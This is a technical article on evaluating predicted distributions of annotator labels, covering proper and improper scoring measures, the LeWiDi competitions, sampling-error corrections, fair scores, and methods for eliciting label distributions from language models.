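For ordered labels, such as ratings, many evaluators use the *Wasserstein distance*. It measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn the prediction into the vote shares. If neighbouring ratings are one unit apart, it equals the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and observed shares at or below each rating. As with the Manhattan distance, each difference is smallest on average when the predicted share is the median of the observed share, which can differ from the true share. Suppose 70% of annotators would give a comment the middle rating, 15% the rating below and 15% the rating above. With four votes, the true distribution has an expected distance of 0.313, while putting all the probability on the middle rating gives a better score of 0.300. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues found that the distance also favours narrow forecasts for numerical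 outcomes. In their simulations with a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, forecasts concentrated on a few points scored better than the true distribution for every sample size up to 25. Squaring the differences, as the ranked probability score does, removes the problem.

The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* compares both distributions with their midpoint and averages the two Kullback–Leibler divergences. It is finite even when one distribution contains zeros, which makes it a popular replacement for cross-entropy. But the votes also enter through the midpoint, inside a logarithm, so the formula is no longer linear in the shares. With one sampled label on the 70/30 comment, the expected divergence is

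$$0.7\,h\!\left(\tfrac{1+p}{2}\right)+0.3\,h\!\left(\tfrac{p}{2}\right)-\tfrac12h(p),$$

where $p$ is the reported chance of yes and $h(x)=-x\ln x-(1-x)\ln(1-x)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$0.7\,\ln\frac{p}{1+p}\;+\;0.3\,\ln\frac{2-p}{1-p}\;=\;0,$$

and the solution is about 82%. With five votes, the best report is about 72% when the true share is 70%, and about 94% when it is 90%. The distortion is smaller than for Manhattan distance but leans toward overconfidence in these cases.

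Some papers report the square root of this divergence, which mathematicians prefer because it is a true distance. Taking the square root makes the incentive to misreport much stronger. With one label on the 70/30 comment, the expected value is 0.415 for the true report and 0.250 for a report of certainty in the majority label. The *Hellinger distance*, which compares the square roots of the probabilities, also rewards misreporting. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues show that when a category's true probability is 25%, a forecast of 10% has a lower expected distance than the true forecast with 1, 2, 5, 6 or 10 observations.

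### The case against cross-entropy

Learning with Disagreements (LeWiDi) is a series of competitions in which research teams predict how annotators' votes will split. The first two, in 2021 and 2023, scored the predicted distributions by cross-entropy. In *Soft metrics for evaluation with disagreements*, Rizzi, Leonardelli and colleagues (2024) examined whether this was a good choice by listing properties that such a measure should have and checking four candidates against them for yes/no items.

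By their count, Manhattan and Euclidean distance have all nine properties, the Jensen–Shannon divergence has six and cross-entropy has two. The properties include symmetry, meaning that swapping the prediction and the votes doesn't change the score, and the *triangle inequality*, meaning that a detour through a third distribution can't be shorter than the direct route. They also include that a smaller error never gets a larger penalty and that every perfect match gets the same score.

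In the paper's examples, cross-entropy can score a closer prediction worse than a more distant one. If the vote shares are 90/10, a prediction of 100/0 is off by 10 percentage points and one of 70/30 by 20, but their cross-entropies are 2.76 and 0.44. The first value should be infinite, and is finite only because the calculation replaces the zero with a tiny number, apparently a trillionth. Using a millionth instead would halve the penalty to 1.38. This is a fair objection to cross-entropy as a competition score, because an arbitrary constant can decide how a team that predicts a few zeros ranks.

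In another example, a perfect prediction scores 0.693 when the votes split 50/50 and 0.325 when they split 90/10. Both values are the entropy of the vote shares, which is the irreducible loss here. It adds the same average of 0.509 to every model's score on those two items, so it cancels when the evaluator compares models, although Rizzi and colleagues consider it an unfair penalty on items that divide people. An evaluator who wants a perfect match to score zero can subtract the entropy without changing the ranking. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues make the same point about scores and divergences in general.

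Rizzi and colleagues also recalculated the 2023 rankings with Manhattan distance instead of cross-entropy, which changed the position of 79% of the teams, by 2.1 places on average. Replacing Manhattan with Euclidean distance changed the position of only 2%. The two distances are proportional on yes/no items, so these changes presumably came from rounding or ties. The choice of measure therefore mattered in practice, but the re-ranking can't show which ranking was better, because the true label distributions are unknown.

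The list of properties treats the vote shares as the exact target, so it ignores that the votes are a small sample. Two of the properties, sum invariance and scale sensitivity, concern how a measure responds when the evaluator shifts or rescales the values. *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* (Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues, 2017) adds a third, unbiased sample gradients, which means that training on samples moves a model in the right direction on average. The Cramér distance, which squares the differences that the Wasserstein distance leaves unsquared, has all three properties, while the Wasserstein distance lacks the third.

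Rizzi and colleagues' "transitivity" property also rules out more than they report. It requires that if prediction A is closer to the votes than prediction B is, then A is closer to B than B is to the votes. Manhattan distance fails this requirement too. Suppose there are two labels, one of which gets 50% of the votes, and A and B predict 60% and 30% for it. The Manhattan distance to the votes is 0.2 for A and 0.4 for B, but A and B are 0.6 apart.

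Squared distance, which the paper did not test, avoids most of the problems the paper identifies with cross-entropy. It is symmetric and bounded, every perfect match scores zero, and on a yes/no item a smaller error always gets a smaller penalty. In the 90/10 example, it gives 0.02 to the 100/0 prediction and 0.08 to the 70/30 one. It does not satisfy the triangle inequality, but a leaderboard does not need that property because it compares each model only with the votes.

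For items with three or more labels, Rizzi and colleagues found even Manhattan and Euclidean distance unsuitable. They want any prediction with the correct top label to score better than any prediction with the wrong one. If annotators split 51/49 on a comment, a measure that met this requirement would score a prediction of 100% for the majority label above a prediction of 49%, which would partly defeat the purpose of predicting distributions.

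### The 2025 competition

Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, describe the third competition, which followed this advice and dropped cross-entropy. It used Manhattan distance for unordered labels and Wasserstein distance for ratings:

| Task | Items | Average votes per item | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony in social media replies | 18,778 | 5.0 | Manhattan |
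| Natural language inference | 500 | 3.9 | Manhattan, adapted for multiple labels |
| Sarcasm, rated 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 4.5 | Wasserstein |
| Paraphrases, rated −5 to 5 | 500 | 4 | Wasserstein |

Both distances reward misreporting at these panel sizes. Leonardelli and colleagues call the new measures intuitive and robust, and note that zero always means a perfect match. But with so few votes, a prediction can match the vote shares perfectly only by luck. A model that predicted the 70/30 split exactly would still average 0.346 on that comment with five votes.

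On the irony task, two teams tied for first place with Manhattan distances of 0.422 and 0.428, a difference that was not statistically significant. A baseline that always predicted the most frequent distribution in the training data scored 0.518.

One of the two teams, PromotionGo, trained its model on the competition's own measure, the Manhattan distance between predictions and vote shares (Huang, Abeynayake and Cui, 2025, *PromotionGo at LeWiDi-2025*). The team started from XLM-R, a multilingual language model. In a comparison without the system's other improvements, training on the Manhattan distance gave a distance 0.034 lower than training on cross-entropy. A third version, trained on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, did much worse. This is strange because the divergence from votes to prediction differs from cross-entropy only by a constant, so both should lead to the same model. The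 gap suggests that the researchers implemented the two losses differently, for example by taking the divergence in the other direction.

In principle, a model trained this way learns to predict medians, so its predictions on lopsided items could be too confident. The paper doesn't show whether this happened, because it doesn't report the model's confidence or any other measure of its predictions. Huang and colleagues say that whether their loss helps on other evaluation criteria still needs testing.

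The other team, Opt-ICL, won the competition overall. Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, gave a language model examples of each annotator's earlier answers and asked it to predict that annotator's next answer. They then averaged these predictions over the people who had labelled an item to get a distribution. The best distribution to submit depended on the competition's measure and on how well calibrated the predictions were, so they tried several versions on development data. The plain average did best for irony and paraphrases. For sarcasm and natural language inference, they submitted an equal blend of that average and the distribution of the model's best guesses, one per annotator.

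A blend of this kind can improve the score even when the original predictions are correct. Suppose each of four annotators independently has a 90% chance of applying a label. The plain average is 90%, the single guesses are all yes, and the blend is 95%. Blending reduces the expected Manhattan distance from 0.262 to 0.231. The blend might instead have corrected predictions that were too cautious, and a better score on these distances doesn't show which happened. Squared distance would show the difference, because moving away from a correct 90% increases it on average.

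Manhattan distance is still used. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) reports it alongside squared distance, which the paper calls a soft Brier score. If the two metrics rank models differently and each item has only a few votes, the ranking by squared distance is more trustworthy.

### Removing the sampling error from the score

Squared distance ranks models correctly on average, but it overstates how far they are from $q$. A perfect prediction for the 70/30 comment has an expected squared distance of 0.084 from five votes, and all of that comes from chance. Mimori, Sasada and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration*, call the uncorrected estimate "severely biased" and derive two unbiased ones for medical images that several experts have labelled. (They also score predictions of how often experts will disagree.)

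The first estimates the expected Brier loss:

$$\sum_k\Big[(p_k-v_k)^2+v_k(1-v_k)\Big].$$

This is the average Brier loss over the individual votes, written in terms of shares. If the votes are 4 to 1 for yes and the model reports 70% for yes, the formula gives $0.02+0.32=0.34$. Scoring the votes one at a time gives the same result, since four losses of 0.18 and one of 0.98 average 0.34.

The second estimates the excess loss:

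$$\sum_k(p_k-v_k)^2\;-\;\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_kv_k(1-v_k).$$

The expected value of $\sum_kv_k(1-v_k)$ is $\frac{m-1}{m}\big(1-\sum_kq_k^2\big)$. Dividing it by $m-1$ gives the sampling term in the expected squared distance, so the subtraction leaves only $\sum_k(p_k-q_k)^2$ in expectation. The formula needs at least two votes per item, because a single vote gives no information about disagreement.

For the same 4-to-1 vote, the squared distance is 0.02 and the correction is $0.32/4=0.08$, so the estimated excess loss is −0.06. A true excess loss can't be negative, but an estimate for one item can. These are all the possible results for a model that correctly reports 70%:

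| Yes votes | Probability | Squared distance | Correction | Estimated excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.8% | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 36.0% | 0.02 | 0.08 | −0.06 |
| 3 | 30.9% | 0.02 | 0.12 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 13.2% | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 2.8% | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Average | | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0 |

The model's true excess loss is zero, so the negative estimates balance the positive ones from unlucky panels. If the evaluator replaced the negative values with zero, the average would rise to 0.052 and a perfect model would appear to have error. The evaluator should therefore keep the negative values and interpret only the average over many items. That average can still fall slightly below zero if the model is very good or the test set is small.

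The correction depends only on the votes, so it is the same for every model and doesn't affect their ranking. It matters when the evaluator wants to report the size of a model's error or compare results across datasets with different numbers of votes. With 100 votes on the 70/30 comment, the sampling term is only 0.004.

### Soft accuracy and related measures

Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025), in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, wanted measures that are easier to interpret than divergences. Borrowing from research on satellite images, where one patch can be part land and part water, they define *soft accuracy* as the overlap between the vote shares and the prediction:

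$$\sum_k\min(v_k,p_k).$$

A soft accuracy of 70% means that the model placed 70% of the votes correctly. For a single item, soft accuracy equals one minus half the Manhattan distance, so the same report is best under both measures. With five votes and a true yes share of 90%, the expected soft accuracy is 88.2% for the honest report of 90% yes and 90% for a report of 100% yes.

The paper also proposes *soft macro F1*, which calculates a similar overlap for each label across the whole test set and then averages over labels, so that rare labels count as much as common ones. This score can reward the opposite mistake. On a large test set where every item has a true yes share of 90% and five votes, reporting 80% scores 0.733, while reporting the true 90% scores 0.672.

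Kurniawan and colleagues compare these measures with one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence and prove that soft accuracy never exceeds it. If the votes split 50/50 and a model predicts 20/80, soft accuracy is 0.70 while the Jensen–Shannon score is above 0.9, which they consider misleadingly close to perfect. Their concern about readability is reasonable, but the size of a score doesn't show which report would score best.

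Another measure in the study, *entropy correlation*, measures whether a model's predictions are more spread out on items where the votes are more spread out. It ignores which labels the model favours, so a model that swapped yes and no on every item, reporting 30% for the 70/30 comment, would do as well as one with every split exactly right. The measure can help show whether a model identifies contested items, but only alongside a proper score.

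The researchers asked 18 lawyers to compare pairs of predictions about which areas of law applied to a client's problem, to find out which measures agree with human judgement. Soft micro F1 (the multi-label version of soft accuracy) and the Jensen–Shannon score were among the measures that best matched the lawyers' preferences. This supports using them to describe a model's output to experts. However, the lawyers judged whether predictions looked accurate, which doesn't test whether a measure rewards predicting the true distribution when only a few people have voted.

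The training results are more useful for choosing a loss. Kurniawan and colleagues compared 14 training methods across six datasets, including training directly on soft measures. Cross-entropy on the individual votes and cross-entropy on the vote shares did best overall. They matched or beat training on the evaluation measure in 23 of 26 settings, even when judged by that measure. PromotionGo's advantage from training on Manhattan distance, which comes from one model on one dataset, may therefore not carry over to other tasks.

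In one setting, a model trained on soft accuracy predicted a share of zero for every test item in a hate speech dataset. The researchers attribute this to the imbalance between the labels. Imbalance could have this effect if most comments get no hate speech votes and the model can't yet tell the comments apart, because the median share is then zero even though the mean is not.

### Estimating entropy from a few votes

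Log loss has no exact counterpart to Mimori and colleagues' correction. Its irreducible part is the entropy of $q$, and no formula based on a fixed number of votes can estimate entropy without bias for every possible $q$. The entropy of the vote shares underestimates the entropy of $q$ on average, because small panels are often unanimous or nearly so by chance. With five votes on the 70/30 comment, the average entropy of the shares is 0.491, while the true value is 0.611. A model that reports exactly 70% therefore has an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.120 from the vote shares, even though its excess log loss is zero.

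Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, studies what this bias does to claims that a model has reached the limit set by human disagreement. A standard approximation for the bias, in bits, is

$$-\frac{K^*-1}{2m\ln2},$$

where $K^*$ is the number of labels that people plausibly use for the item. With three annotators and five plausible emotions, it comes to about −1 bit. Three votes can never show more than 1.6 bits of entropy, so the error is large compared with anything the evaluator could measure.

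The same problem affects estimates of the best possible accuracy. If a model must name one label and the evaluator checks it against a random annotator's label, the lowest possible error rate on the 70/30 comment is 30%. Estimating that rate from the minority share among three votes gives 21% on average.

Inoshita tested several estimators on GoEmotions, a collection of online comments with about 3.4 annotators each. With the labels grouped into seven classes, the raw vote shares gave an estimate of 25.8% for the unavoidable error, and a method designed for small samples gave 39.1%. A widely available classifier had an error of 38.8%, so it had considerable room to improve under the first estimate and none under the second. Depending on the estimator and on how Inoshita adjusted for annotators' mistakes, the unavoidable share of the classifier's error ranged from 38% to 103%, which is impossible.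 The only claim that held under all the paper's checks was that at least about 33% of the classifier's error was unavoidable.

Inoshita avoids a circular comparison by estimating the limit from one group of annotators and scoring the classifier against another. If the same votes were used for both, chance agreement in them would affect both numbers and could make a model look better than any human could be. Splitting the annotators leaves even fewer votes for estimating the entropy, which worsens the bias. An evaluator who only needs to compare models can avoid the problem by scoring them all with log loss on the same votes.

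## Getting a distribution from a language model

An evaluator can directly score the label probabilities that an image classifier outputs, but a language model outputs text, so the evaluator has to decide how to get a prediction $p$ from it. Researchers read the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers, ask it to write a distribution, or ask the same question many times and count the answers. These methods can give very different distributions for the same model and item. Counting only a few answers also makes the Brier loss reward overconfidence.

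### What each method measures

A language model generates text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. To use these *token probabilities*, the evaluator ends the prompt with lettered options, reads the probabilities of "A", "B" and so on as the next token, and rescales them to add up to one. The result is the chance that the model would give each answer to that exact prompt.

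A *stated distribution* is text such as "yes 70%, no 30%". The percentages may differ from how often the model would answer yes or no if asked for a single label.

With *repeated answers*, the evaluator asks the model for one label in each of $k$ separate conversations and uses the label frequencies as the distribution. If the model answers immediately, these frequencies estimate its token probabilities. If it reasons first, they also reflect how its reasoning varies between runs, which a single reading of the token probabilities misses. After writing an argument for yes, a model may put nearly all the probability on yes, even though it might have argued for no in another run.

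*Temperature* affects token probabilities and repeated answers directly. At temperature $T$, the model raises each token probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales before picking. A model with a 70% chance of answering yes at a temperature of 1 has a 77% chance at 0.7, a 99% chance at 0.2 and a 100% chance at 0. When the model states a distribution, temperature changes which percentages it is likely to write but doesn't sharpen the percentages themselves. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) compared stated distributions with repeated answers on a question about travel destinations. The stated distributions covered 34 or 35 destinations at both low and high temperature, while repeated requests for a single destination gave almost the same answer every time.

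### The model's own answer and the annotators' answers

The prompt "Is this comment toxic?" asks for the model's own judgement. If yes is the better label, a model trained to give the best answer should say yes every time, even if it could report that 30% of annotators would disagree. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) argues for this reason against reading token probabilities as probabilities of events, and recommends asking the model to state the probability in its answer.

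The question "What percentage of annotators would call this comment toxic?" elicits $q$. Asking for the most likely human label elicits only the majority label, so a model that predicts a 70/30 split for yes should always answer yes. The frequencies of a model's repeated answers can estimate $q$ only if the prompt tells the model to answer as one randomly chosen annotator and the model varies its answers in the right proportions.

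Language models have been bad at expressing a known distribution through their token probabilities. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) told models the probability that a biased coin would land heads and asked them to simulate a flip. The token probabilities were far from the probability in the prompt. The models did much better when they stated the distribution or wrote out 30 flips in one reply.

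Predicting annotators one at a time can still understate disagreement if the model gives only its best guess for each. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) showed models each annotator's earlier labels, asked for that person's next label at a temperature of 0, and combined the guesses into a distribution. This method took second place in the competition, but the models often predicted unanimity on items where annotators had disagreed. For example, if each of five annotators has a 70% chance of saying yes, the five best guesses are all yes. The winning system, by Sorensen and Choi, averaged the probabilities for each annotator, which would give 70% in this example.

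If the prompt doesn't ask how annotators would split, the distribution a model states may not be a prediction of that split. Wang and Li (*Beyond Hard Labels*, 2026) gave three models the coding instructions for a task and asked for a probability for each category, without mentioning annotator disagreement. The answers still carried some information about the split. On news sentences with five votes each, the average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the vote shares was 0.130 for Claude Sonnet 5's full distribution and 0.259 for its top label alone. For GPT-5.6 Luna on online comments, the difference was much smaller (0.268 against 0.293).

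### Comparisons with human answers

Meister and colleagues compared the methods on opinion surveys and on ratings of how likely people were to read particular books. They asked each model to imitate a demographic group, such as Democrats or women, and measured the total variation distance from that group's real answers:

| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated distribution | 0.229 | 0.291 | 0.244 |
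| 30 answers written in one reply | 0.278 | 0.318 | 0.328 |
| Token probabilities after temperature scaling | 0.273 | 0.296 | 0.469 |
| Token probabilities | 0.550 | 0.455 | 0.495 |

Giving every option the same share would have scored 0.363, better than the raw token probabilities. Temperature scaling removed much of the error for the two GPT models but helped little for Llama. This suggests that most of the GPT models' problem was that their probabilities were too sharp. The 30-answer method is also limited by its sample size, because even 30 random draws from the true distribution would be 0.115 away from it on average.

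*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compares distributions stated by a model with distributions computed from ten repeated answers. The annotation tasks covered hate speech, three kinds of emotion in online comments, and preferences between chatbot replies. Across 120 matched settings, using models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, the stated distribution was closer to the annotators' vote shares in 92.5% of cases. Repeated answers were usually better at predicting the majority label, with the stated distribution ahead in only 28.3% of settings.

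However, Ni and colleagues asked the model what proportion of annotators would give a label when they wanted a stated distribution, but asked for the most likely human label when they collected repeated answers. The second question encourages the same answer every time, so the result doesn't show that repeated answers would do worse if the model had to imitate a random annotator. Counting only ten answers also adds sampling error. Even if a model had exactly the right probabilities for the 70/30 comment, the share in its ten answers would differ from the true share by 11 percentage points on average.

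In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) found a similar advantage for stated distributions on three large surveys about health, politics and values. On a 0 to 100 alignment scale based on the Wasserstein distance, stated distributions averaged 80.1 across five models, and five repeated answers averaged 64.0. Part of that difference is sampling noise, since five answers from a perfect imitator would average only about 83 on a yes/no question with a 70/30 split. The smallest model, OLMo-2 7B, did no better with stated distributions (70.6) than with repeated answers (71.6).

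The researchers then used human answers to some of the questions to learn a correction for the others. After the correction, the two methods scored 85.1 and 84.6, so a developer who has some human distributions to learn from may gain little from choosing one method over the other.

Temperature can spread a model's answers out, but it can't move them to the right labels. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, collected 40 answers from each of four models on 2,000 comments from GoEmotions, ten at each of four temperatures. These are the average Jensen–Shannon divergences from the human vote shares, on a scale from 0 to 1:

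| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.575 | 0.554 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.624 | 0.576 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.636 | 0.568 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.547 | 0.454 |

Three of the models chose disapproval much more often than people did and neutral less often, which no temperature setting would fix. RoBERTa, a much smaller model trained on GoEmotions labels, scored 0.299. Some of its lead could come from memorisation if its training data included any of the test comments. None of these figures could be close to zero, because each comment had only three to five annotators choosing among 28 labels.

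### Prompts and reasoning

Changes to the prompt have had mixed effects. In Kambhatla and colleagues' study, telling the model to imagine belonging to a demographic group raised the score for stated distributions only from 80.1 to 81.1 and left the score for repeated answers at 64.0. Ni and colleagues added five example items to the prompt, each with its split of human labels. This improved predictions in 80% of settings on a random sample of the hate speech data but worsened them in every setting on the chatbot preferences.

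Averaging several stated distributions is more dependable than using one. In *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen3-32B to guess the distribution of annotators' ratings, and averaged ten guesses per item. The average beat a single guess on all four competition datasets. On the sarcasm dataset, for example, it reduced the Wasserstein distance from 1.00 to 0.91. The direction of this result is expected, because the distance from the averaged guess to the votes can't be greater than the average of the ten guesses' distances. The same is true of the Brier loss and log loss.

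Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, read the token probabilities of seven open reasoning models on ChaosNLI before and after reasoning. Reasoning brought the probabilities closer to the 100 human votes in nearly every case. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on the SNLI pairs, the Jensen–Shannon divergence fell from 0.145 to 0.119. Sometimes the distribution improved while the top answer became less accurate. For Qwen3-30B on MNLI, the divergence fell from 0.093 to 0.080, but accuracy also fell, from 68.8% to 64.4%.

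Ni and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 models, which were trained by rewarding answers that a program can check, with conventional models built on the same base. On items where annotators were closely split, the R1 models stated better distributions than the conventional models in only 18% of settings. Asking the conventional models to reason step by step improved their predictions in 70% of settings. So reasoning can help a given model even if training on problems with a single right answer makes predictions worse. Chen and colleagues instead compared the same model at two moments. A reasoning model that has to answer before reasoning is working in a way it wasn't trained for, which may account for some of the improvement they measured.

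The closely split items are a weak test, though. Ni and colleagues chose items with a minority share between a third and a half, so a model that always reported 50% would never miss by more than 17 percentage points. The models they tested had average errors of 19 to 29 points. A better result on this subset may only mean that a model reports values closer to 50%.

Chen and colleagues also gave each model reasoning written by another model. On MNLI, the reasoning accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy but only 9% of the variation in divergence from the human votes. Most of the remaining variation in divergence depended on which model received the reasoning. The reasoning therefore determines the top answer, but the probabilities of the other answers depend mainly on the model that receives it.

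### How sampled answers break a proper rule

If a model gives one answer per item and gets a point for matching one random annotator, its expected score is the average probability it gives to the observed label. It therefore scores highest by always giving the majority answer. On the 70/30 comment, the majority answer matches 70% of the time, while answering in the same 70/30 proportions as the annotators matches 58% of the time.

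Collecting several answers and applying the Brier loss to their frequencies reduces this problem without removing it. Let $p$ now be the model's underlying probabilities, $f$ the frequencies among $k$ independent answers, and $K$ the sampled label, with $e_K$ its one-hot vector. The evaluator calculates the *plug-in* Brier loss, $\sum_j(f_j-e_{K,j})^2$. For each label $j$, the frequency $f_j$ has mean $p_j$ and variance $p_j(1-p_j)/k$, and the annotator's 0 or 1 has mean $q_j$ and variance $q_j(1-q_j)$. The model's answers are independent of the annotator's, so the variances add:

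$$\mathbb{E}\,(f_j-e_{K,j})^2=(p_j-q_j)^2+\frac{p_j(1-p_j)}{k}+q_j(1-q_j).$$

Summing over the labels gives

$$\underbrace{\sum_j(p_j-q_j)^2}_{\text{excess loss}}+\underbrace{\frac1k\Big(1-\sum_jp_j^2\Big)}_{\text{noise from sampled answers}}+\underbrace{1-\sum_jq_j^2}_{\text{irreducible loss}}.$$

Having few annotators adds a similar term, but it depends on $q$, so it is the same for every model. The noise from sampling a model's answers depends on $p$ and is zero for a model that always gives the same answer and largest for one that spreads its answers evenly. The plug-in loss therefore favours models whose answers vary less.

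For a yes/no item where a share $a$ would say yes, the part that the model can influence is $2(p-a)^2+2p(1-p)/k$, where $p$ is its underlying chance of yes. With two or more answers, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$p=\frac{2ka-1}{2(k-1)},$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1. With one answer, the squared terms cancel and the expected loss is a straight line in $p$, so the best value is at one end. For the 70/30 comment:

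| Answers sampled, $k$ | Best underlying chance of yes | Expected loss at that value | Expected loss at 70% | Expected loss at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.600 | 0.840 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 90% | 0.590 | 0.630 | 0.600 |
| 5 | 75% | 0.500 | 0.504 | 0.600 |
| 10 | 72% | 0.461 | 0.462 | 0.600 |

With ten answers, the incentive to misreport on this comment is tiny. It is stronger for lopsided items, because a model that gives $k$ answers scores best by always giving the majority label when at least $1-1/(2k)$ of annotators would choose it. That threshold is 90% for five answers and 95% for ten. With three possible labels and five answers, a model also scores best by never giving a label that fewer than about 7% of annotators would choose.

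Comparing models with different numbers of answers is riskier. A model with exactly the right probabilities has an expected loss of 0.504 from five answers and 0.441 from twenty, so a model could score better than an equally good one just because it gave more answers.

### Fair scores

Weather forecasters have the same problem with *ensembles*, sets of simulations that start from slightly different conditions. If 14 of 20 simulations produce rain, the forecast chance of rain is 70%. Ferro (2014), in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*, considers a single simulation on a day with a 25% chance of rain. If the simulation produces rain 25% of the time, as it should, its average squared error is 3/8. A simulation that never produces rain has a lower average squared error of 1/4.

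A score is *fair* in Ferro's sense if its expected value, averaged over both the sampled forecasts and the observed outcome, is best when the two come from the same distribution. For the Brier loss, the evaluator can achieve this by subtracting an estimate of the noise:

$$\sum_j(f_j-e_{K,j})^2\;-\;\frac{1}{k-1}\Big(1-\sum_jf_j^2\Big).$$

The subtracted term has the same form as the correction for few annotators, with the model's answers in place of the votes. On average it equals the noise term, so subtracting it leaves the ordinary expected Brier loss for $p$. *On the effect of ensemble size on the discrete and continuous ranked probability scores* (Ferro, Richardson and Weigel, 2008) gives the same correction for any number of categories.

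The corrected loss also has a simpler form. The ordinary Brier loss is $\sum_jp_j^2-2p_K+1$, where $\sum_jp_j^2$ is the probability that two of the model's answers agree. The fair version estimates this probability by the share of pairs of answers that agree. Suppose a model answers yes four times and no once. Six of the ten pairs agree, so its loss is $0.6-1.6+1=0$ if the annotator says yes and $0.6-0.4+1=1.2$ if the annotator says no. The plug-in losses are 0.08 and 1.28.

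A model that answers yes five times also gets a loss of 0 when the annotator says yes. Ferro explains that fairness requires this tie. If a unanimous set of answers scored better than a set with one dissent, a model could improve its score by suppressing its rare answers.

With one answer per item, the correction divides by zero, and no other formula works in its place. The expected score from a single answer is a weighted average of the expected scores for each possible answer, so the model does best by always giving the answer with the best expected score. The only fair scores for one answer are those under which all reasonable models tie. So an evaluator needs at least two answers per item from the model, even though one label from an annotator is enough.

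The correction also requires independent answers. According to *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026), the correction no longer targets the proper score when ensemble members depend on each other. Suppose the true distribution is 70% yes, and a model writes ten answers in one reply, always with seven yeses and three noes. The frequencies have no sampling noise, but the correction still subtracts 0.047, which lowers the expected loss to 0.373, below the true distribution's 0.42. The evaluator should treat such a list as a stated distribution and score it with the ordinary Brier loss.

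The plug-in loss is the right choice if the frequencies themselves will be used. For example, if a moderation tool always samples five answers from a model and shows users the resulting percentages, the noise in those percentages is a real error. The fair loss instead evaluates the underlying probabilities, as if the tool could sample unlimited answers. To estimate the plug-in loss for a tool that will use $M$ answers, the evaluator can subtract $\frac{M-k}{M(k-1)}\big(1-\sum_jf_j^2\big)$ from the plug-in loss for $k$ answers, following Ferro and colleagues.

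### Log loss and zero counts

Log loss is infinite if an annotator gives a label that never appeared among the model's answers, and one such case makes the average over the test set infinite. With five answers from a model that has the 70/30 split exactly right, the annotator's label is missing from the answers about 5% of the time, and with ten answers about 0.8% of the time.

The usual remedy is *smoothing*, which adds a small constant to the count for every label before calculating the frequencies. Adding 1 to each count turns five yeses and no noes into 6/7 and 1/7. The losses are then finite, but the rule still isn't proper for the underlying probabilities. With five answers on the 70/30 comment, the model scores best if its underlying chance of yes is about 81% when the constant is 1, 74% when it is 0.5, and 62% when it is 0.01. A large constant pulls the frequencies toward an even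 split, so the model scores better by being overconfident. With a tiny constant, the penalty for a missing label is so large that the model scores better by giving the minority answer more often than people do.

No exact correction exists for log loss, because the average of any score based on $k$ answers is a polynomial in the underlying probabilities and a logarithm is not. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) derives a fair version for numerical forecasts that follow a normal distribution, but it doesn't apply to categories. Evaluators should therefore use log loss only with token probabilities or stated distributions, and score repeated answers with the fair Brier loss.

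### A procedure for evaluators

1. Ask about the annotators. The prompt should describe the population, include the instructions that the annotators received, and ask what share would give each label. If the evaluator uses repeated answers instead, the prompt should ask for the answer of one randomly chosen annotator. Scores from a prompt that asks for the model's own opinion belong in a separate column.

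2. Vary the order of the options, since a model may favour whichever comes first. If the probability of yes is 80% when yes is first and 60% when it is second, the prediction is the average, 70%. For repeated answers, the evaluator should draw a new random order each time. Using a fixed number of answers from each order makes the frequencies less variable than the fair correction assumes.

3. Add up the probability of every valid form of each label, such as "yes" and "Yes", and check how much is left over. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) describes replies that start with "As an AI model I cannot", so that some of the first-token probability goes to "As". If yes has 35%, no has 15% and invalid tokens have the rest, rescaling gives 70/30, but this describes only half of the model's likely replies. The evaluator should report the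 average invalid probability next to the score. OpenAI's interface also showed only the 20 likeliest tokens for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a label missing from that list doesn't have a probability of zero.

4. Use single-token codes for long labels where possible. Otherwise the evaluator has to multiply the probabilities of the tokens that make up each label, as Sorensen and Choi did for two of the competition's datasets.

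5. Choose a fallback for refusals and unusable replies before the test, such as equal shares for all labels. Kambhatla and colleagues rescaled stated distributions that didn't add up to one, which is harmless, and discarded invalid replies. Discarding whole items would let a model improve its average by refusing the comments that divide people. With a fallback, refusing can't have a lower expected loss than reporting the true split. For repeated answers, the evaluator can keep asking until there are $k$ valid ones, up to a fixed limit, and then use the fallback.

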